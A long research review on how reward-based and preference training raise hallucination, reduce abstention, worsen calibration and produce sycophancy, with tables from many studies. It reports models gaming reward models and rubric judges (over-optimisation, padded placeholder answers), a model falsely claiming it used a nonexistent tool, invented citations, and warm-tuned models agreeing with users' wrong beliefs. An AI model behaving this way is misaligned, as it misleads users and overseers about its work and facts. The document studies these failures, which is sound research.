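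The exam argument identifies the best strategy under a scoring rule, but training might not find it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, illustrates how it could. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and, in its simplest form, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard problem, of which one is correct, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. The correct answer gets +7/8, and each of the others gets −1/8. The algorithm therefore discourages the refusals exactly as much as the wrong answers, and makes the successful guess more probable.

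If all eight answers earn nothing, the reward doesn't push the model in either direction, so a question with no answer would not teach it to guess. The pressure against refusing comes from answerable questions, and any effect on unanswerable ones carries over from them.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this spillover in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Two were pre-trained models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. The prompts included an instruction to write "I don't know." in a box if the model did not know the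 answer, but every training problem had an answer, so writing this never earned a reward.

They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions. They used 600 school-level word problems from UMWP. SUM, their own set, contains competition problems that another model had altered, for example by deleting a necessary detail, and its 246 test problems had passed a human check. SelfAware has 1,032 factual questions without known answers, such as where all aliens are located. It is the best test of spillover because its questions don't involve mathematics.

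In one SUM problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the model has to find the erased number. The altered version leaves out the original condition that the integers start at 1. A model with the standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

The table gives the share of questions on which each model refused after training.

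| Model | UMWP (mathematics) | SUM (mathematics) | SelfAware (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Shi, Zhao and Song report that refusals fell for every model on every set, and they call this loss a hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%, and this is the only starting rate they give as a number. They plot the others, and say the models' average refusal rates were between 0 and 20% at the start of training. The models therefore lost most of an ability that was already weak. In describing the training curves, they also say that Llama's average was 20–25% when it was trained without any unanswerable problems, which is hard to reconcile with final rates of 0% and 1%.

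Another result supports the view that the reward caused the drop in refusals. When a tenth of the training problems were replaced with unanswerable ones and refusals on those were rewarded, three of the four models refused most of the unanswerable test questions, including the factual ones.

The study's weak point is that it counts a response as a refusal only if it contains the exact phrase "I don't know." in a box. A model that explained why a problem could not be solved but left out the phrase would be counted as hallucinating. The same rule applied before and after training, so its strictness alone cannot explain the fall in refusals. But training could change how a model declines as well as how often, and this measure cannot separate the two.

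A model can also fail to refuse without giving a false answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave 1,000 SUM problems to five reasoning models and limited each response to 10,000 tokens. Some responses abstained and some invented the missing information. Others repeated the same reasoning until they hit the limit, without reaching a conclusion. A metric that counts boxed refusals classifies these unfinished responses as hallucinations.

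When Liu, Liu and colleagues interrupted the unfinished responses and asked for an answer, the models said "I don't know" in more than half of the cases. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier's accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable problems was usually above 80%. So the models often had the information they needed to abstain, as one would expect if training had discouraged them from using it. However, the study did not compare the models with versions from before their reasoning training, so it cannot show that the training caused the failure to abstain.

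### Refusals at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader measure, with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions that covered unknown facts, false premises, missing details and matters of opinion. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for the missing detail or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Another language model made these judgements and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main score, abstention recall, is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

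This benchmark can measure the effect of each training stage separately because the developers of the Tülu 3 models published a copy after each stage. They started with Meta's pre-trained Llama 3.1 and applied supervised fine-tuning. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, on mathematics and on following precise instructions.

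| After this stage | Abstention recall, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Abstention recall, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Here rewarding correct answers lowered abstention by one or two percentage points, but both finished models still abstained more often than the pre-trained models they came from. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Tülu's training data included examples from one of the collections in the benchmark. On questions with missing context, fine-tuning lowered recall overall, most sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the supervised data contained few such questions.

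They found much larger losses in two reasoning models, which they compared with the instruction-tuned models that each came from.

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, its reasoning version | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 43% | 80% |

Recall fell by an average of 24 points while accuracy on answerable questions rose. It fell even on mathematics and science, which the reasoning training covered, and the models often made up the missing context. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The judge detected more expressions of doubt when it was given the written reasoning as well as the final answers, which shows that the models could express uncertainty in their reasoning and omit it from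 the answer.

Both models learned by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text that other models had written, not directly from a reward for correct answers. The reward could still have contributed to these losses indirectly, since DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the text for the Llama version, was trained with such rewards. But a simpler explanation is that almost every example ended with a definite answer, so the models learned to give one too.

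OpenAI's o1 is a counterexample to any general rule that training a model to reason leads to low abstention recall. OpenAI trained it to reason with reinforcement learning, yet its recall was 66%, close to the 69% of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. Its accuracy was 80%, against 75% for GPT-4o. Its recall was also 20 points higher than that of the two open reasoning models with about the same accuracy. OpenAI has not published the model that o1 started from, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its recall fell during training.

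### Mathematics training and invented tools

The spillover described so far concerns refusals. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) looked for it in tool use. For each of 296 tools, they wrote two requests that the model could not fulfil. In one condition the model had no tools, and the request named one that did not exist. For example, a user asked the model to use a tool called get_restaurant_address to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the other condition the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each response invented a tool, misused the irrelevant one or gave an answer that only the missing tool could have supplied.

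In the spillover experiment, Yin and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model's accuracy on held-out problems rose, so did its rate of tool hallucination in both conditions. This is the strongest sign in these studies that rewarding correct answers in one subject can produce fabrication in another, rather than only fewer refusals. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because they did not train a second model on GSM8K without written reasoning for comparison. They also plot the increase without giving figures.

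They did make this comparison when they trained the same model on tool use itself. The training tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic collection in which the tools needed for each task are always available. One version called tools directly, while the other had to write out its reasoning first. Both were trained with the same data, reward and settings.

| Model | Hallucination, no tools available | Hallucination, irrelevant tool only | Reward on SynTool |
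|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training with reasoning only slightly reduced the model's ability to follow instructions. Its score fell from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, which tests simple instructions, and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which combines several. On a separate test of tool use with unfamiliar tools, its score rose from 13.6 to 23.5, although it also invented missing tools much more often. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given barely helped, lowering the rate of invented tools when none were provided from 90.2% to 87.5%.

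The no-tools condition is the better measure. In the irrelevant-tool condition, the prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think and then call functions if needed, which resembles the training format and encourages a call. But the no-tools requests are also somewhat misleading, because a user who asks for a tool by name implies that it exists.

Other models show the same pattern, but with smaller increases. Qwen3 has a thinking mode that users can switch on and off without changing the model's parameters. Switching it on raised the no-tools rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32-billion one. Among much larger models, the rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for its reasoning counterpart R1, and 1.0% for Kimi-K2 and 4.4% for its reasoning version. Even with reasoning, Kimi-K2 was far more reliable than the small Qwen model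 was before any extra training. The jump to 90% is therefore better evidence about intensive training of a 7-billion-parameter model than about reasoning models in general.

### The same reward, very different results

The exam argument predicts one part of the SynTool result, that both versions became more likely to invent tools. The right tools were always available in training, so neither version was ever rewarded for reporting that one was missing. But the two versions had the same reward, so the reward alone cannot explain why one ended at 41.4% and the other at 90.2%.

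The version with reasoning may simply have learned more. Its reward on SynTool rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the direct version. If its tool hallucination had risen as much per unit of reward as the direct version's did, it would have gained about 25 points, but it gained 55. Greater progress could thus account for a little under half of the increase, though there is no particular reason to expect hallucination to rise linearly with reward. A better test would compare the two versions at the same reward, using the copies of the model that Yin and colleagues saved every 100 steps.

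Another possibility is that GRPO reinforces assumptions the model makes while reasoning. GRPO does not judge each step separately, so when the final answer is correct, it makes every token that led there more probable, including any step where the model assumed something and carried on. A model that reasons writes many such steps and so has more opportunity to learn the habit. If the effect depends on both the reward and the reasoning, that would fit the modest effect of direct training and the large effect of training with reasoning. It would also fit the finding by Liu, Liu and colleagues that models often recognise a problem as unanswerable partway through and continue anyway. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

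Yin and colleagues propose a third explanation, that training for reasoning damages the model's internal representations of tool requests. They passed the same inputs through the model before and after GSM8K training and compared its activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures whether inputs that had similar activations before training still have similar activations afterwards, and gives a score of 1 if the pattern of similarities is identical. The score stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests.

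Training on SynTool did not produce this imbalance. Representations of tool tasks and of mathematics problems drifted by similar amounts, with scores of about 0.86 to 0.88 in the first few layers. Yet this training produced the 90% hallucination rate. If damage to tool representations were the main cause of the hallucinations, one would expect those representations to have drifted more than the mathematics ones.

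They also looked for activations that distinguish the trained model's correct responses from its hallucinated ones. A simple classifier did best when it used the running total passed between the later layers. Its accuracy was about 64%, a little over 14 percentage points above chance, which is a weak signal. They did not alter the activations to see whether the responses changed, so the experiment cannot show that the activations cause the hallucinations.

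### The record of newer models

Training a model to reason also removes some errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Writing out steps might also help a model recall facts, since it can list what it knows about a subject before answering. The accuracy gains of the two reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* are consistent with this, because many of its answerable questions are about facts, but better reading or calculation could also explain the gains.

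The opposite concern, that reasoning models hallucinate more than others, became prominent with OpenAI's o3 (2025). Yin and colleagues cite the o3 system card, the report that OpenAI published with the model, as evidence for this, as do Shi, Zhao and Song. But that comparison is between released products, which differ in their data and much else besides reasoning, so it doesn't establish that reasoning is the cause.

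Models released since then have improved in at least one area, citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated this test on newer models. Invented citations were rare in the answers of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, though some other models still produced them.

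Queen and Zou retested this finding and 49 other published ones on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. Invented citations and miscounted letters had expired. Hallucinations in specialised subjects had weakened but not disappeared, and so had invented names of software packages, the closest item on their list to invented tools.

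Correct-answer rewards are now a standard part of training for reasoning, so the decline in invented citations is evidence that they do not inevitably make a finished model hallucinate more. It is weaker evidence that the rewards are harmless, because developers may have offset the effect with other training, or the newer models may know more. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a reward when the search finds nothing useful.

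Other recent tests are less encouraging. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of research. The share of invalid citations ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Hunyuan. Neither online search nor prompts to reason step by step had a consistent effect. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also found that models still invent references when they can search the web. These results are compatible with Queen and Zou's, because both papers appeared before the newest models that Queen and Zou tested, and the prompts differed. The risk of receiving a fake reference seems to depend heavily on the model.

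Correct citations also don't guarantee correct answers to other questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a test in which models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families had to decide which of two similar scientists a paragraph described. One detail in the paragraph ruled out the wrong candidate, and the models could not search the web. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In many cases the model chose the wrong scientist even though it answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact on its own.

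## Training for human approval and reward-model scores

A program can check a sum or test code, but it cannot mark a letter of complaint or an explanation of a mortgage. So for most requests, developers train on human approval, as predicted by a reward model. The reward model's score is a proxy metric, like BLEU and ROUGE, because the answer that people are likely to choose may not be the true one.

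### From choices to a score

The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one an annotator picked. It gives each answer a score *r*. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, that the choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

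$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If the reward model scores one answer two points above another, it gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance of being preferred. Training minimises −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the answer the annotator picked. This loss is 0.13 if that answer scored two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scored two points lower. Truth affects the score only through the annotators' choices. If they cannot tell that a date is wrong, and prefer an answer with a date to one that expresses doubt, the reward model learns to give the answer with the date a higher score.

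The language model is then fine-tuned to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started as. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are. It is the average of ln(π/π_ref), the log of the ratio of the probabilities they give to an answer, over the answers that the model in training writes. It is zero if the two models are identical. The penalty λ sets the cost of moving away from the start.

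The best solution to this problem multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*r*/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model responds to a hard question with "I don't know" 80% of the time and a confident guess 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the guess one point higher. The best solution is then to guess 40% of the time with λ = 1, 65% with λ = 0.5 and 97% with λ = 0.2. If the penalty is weak (small λ), a mild bias in the reward model can therefore make the model guess almost every time. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same theoretical solution but needs no separate reward model.

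### The over-optimisation law

The best-known measurements of what happens when this optimisation goes too far come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true reward.

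The true reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. *R* is the gain over the starting model, so zero means that training has achieved nothing. The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln *d*, which makes the peak fall at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) and the return to zero at *d* = *e*^(α/β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *e*³, or about 20, and the gain has vanished by *e*⁴, or about 55.

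| *d* | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.24 |
| 20 | 400 | 5.02 |
| 30 | 900 | 4.49 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3.11 |
| 55 | 3,025 | −0.10 |

In the experiments, the proxy's score eventually grew roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress across the whole table.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall, because if its score were the true reward plus independent noise, then under simple assumptions the true reward would grow more slowly than the proxy's score but would never decline.

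Larger proxies and more comparisons both delayed or reduced the damage, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier, but at any given distance from the starting model the true reward was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

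The law is weaker evidence about hallucination than its fame suggests. The "true" reward was a large reward model's estimate of general human preference, and nobody counted false statements. Because that model's scores were treated as correct by definition, the set-up also leaves out cases where people prefer a wrong answer.

### Later tests of the law

The problem persists without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries written by people. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the models performed best after a quarter of the training data. Gao's formula fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than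 the formula's logarithmic term.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. They prove that the achievable gain grows at most in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

up to constants, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence. Moving further from the starting model therefore stops helping once *K* reaches about ln *M*, and extra data raises that ceiling very slowly. Going from 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √ln *M* by only 3%. The formula closely matched tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. But these tests chose among or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so they did not check the formula under actual reinforcement learning.

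A stronger reward model helps, but nobody has shown that it solves the problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making answers longer, whereas answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round.

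The same pattern appears with rubrics, a newer kind of reward for which a language model checks each answer against written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, using the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of medical prompts with criteria written by physicians. Both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria such as "well-organized".

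Quality clearly fell on prompts from outside the training set, though these were still medical and scientific. The score also falls when an answer leaves something out, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the model made more false statements.

### Higher scores for sounding sure

Training for human approval can cause confident errors more directly if the reward model favours confidence itself. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* using RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and explained the scale to the reward model.

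When two copies of the same answer differed only in an added line stating high or low confidence, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher. This held for both the better and the worse answers. When the better answer was marked low-confidence and the worse one high-confidence, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the added lines. Leng and colleagues found the same bias in a model trained with DPO when they used it to score answers.

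Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice common-sense questions. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning used a broad range of ratings. After preference training, which used a reward model for one and DPO for the other, their ratings were concentrated in the highest bins. In further experiments on six test collections, ordinary training against a reward model generally raised accuracy but made calibration worse.

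The bias probably contributes to the overconfidence, but less directly than it appears to. In those further experiments, the standard training prompts did not ask for a confidence rating, so the reward model had few if any ratings to reward. It may instead have given higher scores to assertive wording, and learning to write assertively may have led the language model to give higher confidence ratings too. When Leng and colleagues corrected a reward model for the bias, the language models trained with it were better calibrated, which supports a causal role for the reward.

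### Calibration before and after preference training

Preference training also affects the probabilities a model gives its answers. On a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 after pre-training to 0.074 after reinforcement learning. This is about a tenfold increase, although a gap of 7 percentage points is still modest.

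*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares versions of Mistral-7B from three stages of training. The pre-trained and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version that also had DPO was significantly worse. The paper attributes this to the loss functions. If 70% of the training examples answer a question one way, ordinary next-token training has its lowest loss when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7. The DPO loss does not reward matching these frequencies. For any single pair, it always falls as the model widens the gap between the preferred answer and the other one.

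A larger test counted the errors that matter most to users, those made with near certainty. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 trivia questions to the published versions of Tülu 3, which was built from Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the model's confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities of its words, and counted the answer as confident if that mean was 0.95 or more. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

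| After this stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.5% | 0.3% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 92% |
| Preference training | 21.3% | 2.8% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 87% |

The paper emphasises that confident errors rose more than thirteenfold, from 63 to 852, but confident correct answers also became almost four times as common. For a user who trusts only confident answers, the risk of error rose from 4% to 13%. The final stage rewarded correct mathematics and following precise instructions, not trivia, so the 231 confident errors it added are spillover. In *AbstentionBench*, the same stage reduced abstention by only one or two points.

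These figures need some caution because the paper's tables give different counts of confident errors (23, 38 and 63) for the same pre-trained Llama model and are inconsistent about whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy. However, confident errors increase severalfold in every table.

The chat format accounts for part of the increase. Chat models normally receive questions wrapped in markers that show who is speaking. When Huang, Li and colleagues removed these markers, the confident errors of Llama 3 8B's chat version fell from 637 to 108, while those of Mistral-7B's fell only from 1,630 to 864. The pre-trained versions made 18 and 63 such errors, respectively. The researchers conclude that changed parameters explain most of the overconfidence, but the chat format accounted for about 85% of Llama's increase. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes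 a related effect, in which instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

Huang, Li and colleagues also tested the effect of longer preference training. They started with the chat version of Mistral-7B, which made 1,615 confident errors on the trivia questions, and trained it with DPO on a general collection of ranked chatbot answers. One pass through the data left the number almost unchanged, at 1,630. After eight passes, the model made 2,409 confident errors, and its accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. After ten, confident errors were down to 2,137, but accuracy had fallen further, to 42.9%. This is one of the few direct tests of whether too much optimisation causes confident errors outside the target task, and the results suggest that it does, although a normal amount of extra training did little harm.

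### Warmth, sadness and false beliefs

People may also approve of an answer because it is warm. In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effects of training models for warmth alone. They used supervised fine-tuning without a reward model, but they suggest that human raters may favour warmth over correctness and so teach models to do the same.

The five models were Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Their error rates on medical and factual questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points when the questions were asked on their own. Real users often add something about themselves, so Ibrahim and colleagues added a sentence to the questions about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or the importance of the answer. In other versions, the user also suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of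 France? I think the answer is London."

| Added to the question | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract by Ibrahim and colleagues gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points in the warm models' error rates, well above the average rise of 7.4 points for questions with nothing added. Anger, happiness and closeness in the user's message made no significant difference. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, a behaviour called sycophancy. They also made errors when the user had expressed no opinion. For example, most models call the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack a hoax, but one warm model called coughing "an interesting response"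 and treated the idea as plausible.

This is a direct case of spillover because the training was meant to change only the tone. GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's replies with instructions to preserve their meaning and factual accuracy, and the researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. If the other 3,600 or so were as faithful as those 50, the training data contained no new falsehoods for the models to copy. The warm models' answers were about 16% shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points, so shorter answers alone don't explain the additional errors.

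Models trained on cold rewrites of the same replies made fewer errors than the warm ones in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in learning rate as well as style. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and cold training was unstable at the rate used for the warm version, so Ibrahim and colleagues cut it by more than half. The open models had identical settings for both styles.

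Instructing the original models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user stated a wrong belief. This suggests that the models had already learned to associate warmth with agreement, perhaps from human writing, in which people often soften hard truths to spare each other's feelings. Fine-tuning would then strengthen that association.

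### Preference training that reduces fabrication

Training on human preferences can also make a model more truthful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The rewards came from a model trained on annotators' rankings of answers. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the information provided, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

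The preference stage may not have caused this improvement. OpenAI published separate results for each stage when it announced the models, with slightly different figures for the finished model.

| Model | Made-up information | Score for truthfulness on common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41% | 22% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8% | 21% |
| InstructGPT | 17% | 41% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the fabrication, and preference training brought some of it back. But preference training also reduced another kind of hallucination, doubling the score on questions that invite common misconceptions. Supervised fine-tuning had left that score unchanged.

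OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar split between accuracy and confidence in GPT-4, with post-training improving the model's factuality but damaging its calibration. OpenAI had partly aimed the reward at factual accuracy by training its reward models on extra comparisons based on ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) replaced human approval with an estimate of truth in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They had a model write several answers to each question and ranked the answers automatically, either by checking their claims against Wikipedia or by using the model's own confidence in the claims. They then used DPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on the resulting pairs. These models had an error rate 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than Llama-2-chat, which Meta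 had trained on human preferences for helpfulness and safety. DPO therefore does not necessarily make a model less truthful, but the tests covered the same kinds of question as the training, so they could not show whether the improvement carried over to other subjects.

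## Models specialised for science and finance

Developers also fine-tune models on the literature of one field, hoping for an assistant that knows materials science or company accounts better than a general chatbot does. Most tests of these models cover the same field. If a specialised model hallucinates more on them than the model it came from, the training hasn't done what it was meant to do. That matters a great deal to users, but it isn't spillover in the usual sense.

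### Seven scientific models and their bases

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on SciFactCheck, a benchmark of 2,500 scientific concepts, with 500 from each of five fields ranging from engineering to the humanities. Most of the concepts came from highly cited survey articles. Each model wrote a paragraph of about 200 words on every concept and listed references to support it. Seven of the models specialise in science, and the researchers compared each one with the general-purpose model it was built from.

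They looked for three kinds of error. One is the unverifiable claim, which no trusted source supports. Two programs checked for these statement by statement. OpenFActScore checks each statement against the survey article and reports the share that the article supports, with a deduction for very short answers. VeriScore searches the web instead and also rewards a paragraph for making enough supported claims. VeriScore costs more to run, so only three of the seven pairs have results from it.

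Overclaiming means stating a finding more broadly or more firmly than the evidence allows. No program measures this directly, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues used two proxies. A classifier rated how certain each sentence sounded on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average log probability of the model's tokens indicated its internal confidence.

For false citations, they looked up each reference in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, and counted it as genuine if a sufficiently similar title existed. If a model lists *n* references and *v* of them are genuine, its score for that concept is

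$$\text{CiteVal} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{v}{n}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{v}{5},\, 1\right)$$

where 5 is the median number of references across all models and concepts. A model that lists ten references, half of them fake, scores 0.67. One that lists a single genuine reference and no fakes scores 0.33, and one that lists nothing scores zero. The score therefore penalises missing references as well as invented ones.

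The table gives the average for each base model and then for its specialised version. Token probabilities are converted from the published log values.

| Specialised model (base) | Supported claims, OpenFActScore | Token probability | Certainty of wording | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu-7b (Tulu-2-7b) | 0.63 → 0.63 | 85% → 80% | 4.77 → 4.82 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| SciLitLLM1.5-7B (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.65 → 0.60 | 89% → 84% | 4.78 → 4.75 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
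| OpenScholar-8B (Llama-3.1-8B) | 0.65 → 0.63 | 70% → 69% | 4.79 → 4.79 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| S1-Base-8B (Qwen3-8B) | 0.67 → 0.61 | 91% → 87% | 4.85 → 4.91 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| SciLitLLM1.5-14B (Qwen2.5-14B) | 0.67 → 0.60 | 89% → 90% | 4.81 → 4.79 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| S1-Base-32B (Qwen3-32B) | 0.66 → 0.61 | 86% → 90% | 4.83 → 4.85 | 0.373 → 0.231 |
| SciTulu-70b (Tulu-2-70b) | 0.66 → 0.66 | 81% → 84% | 4.79 → 4.80 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

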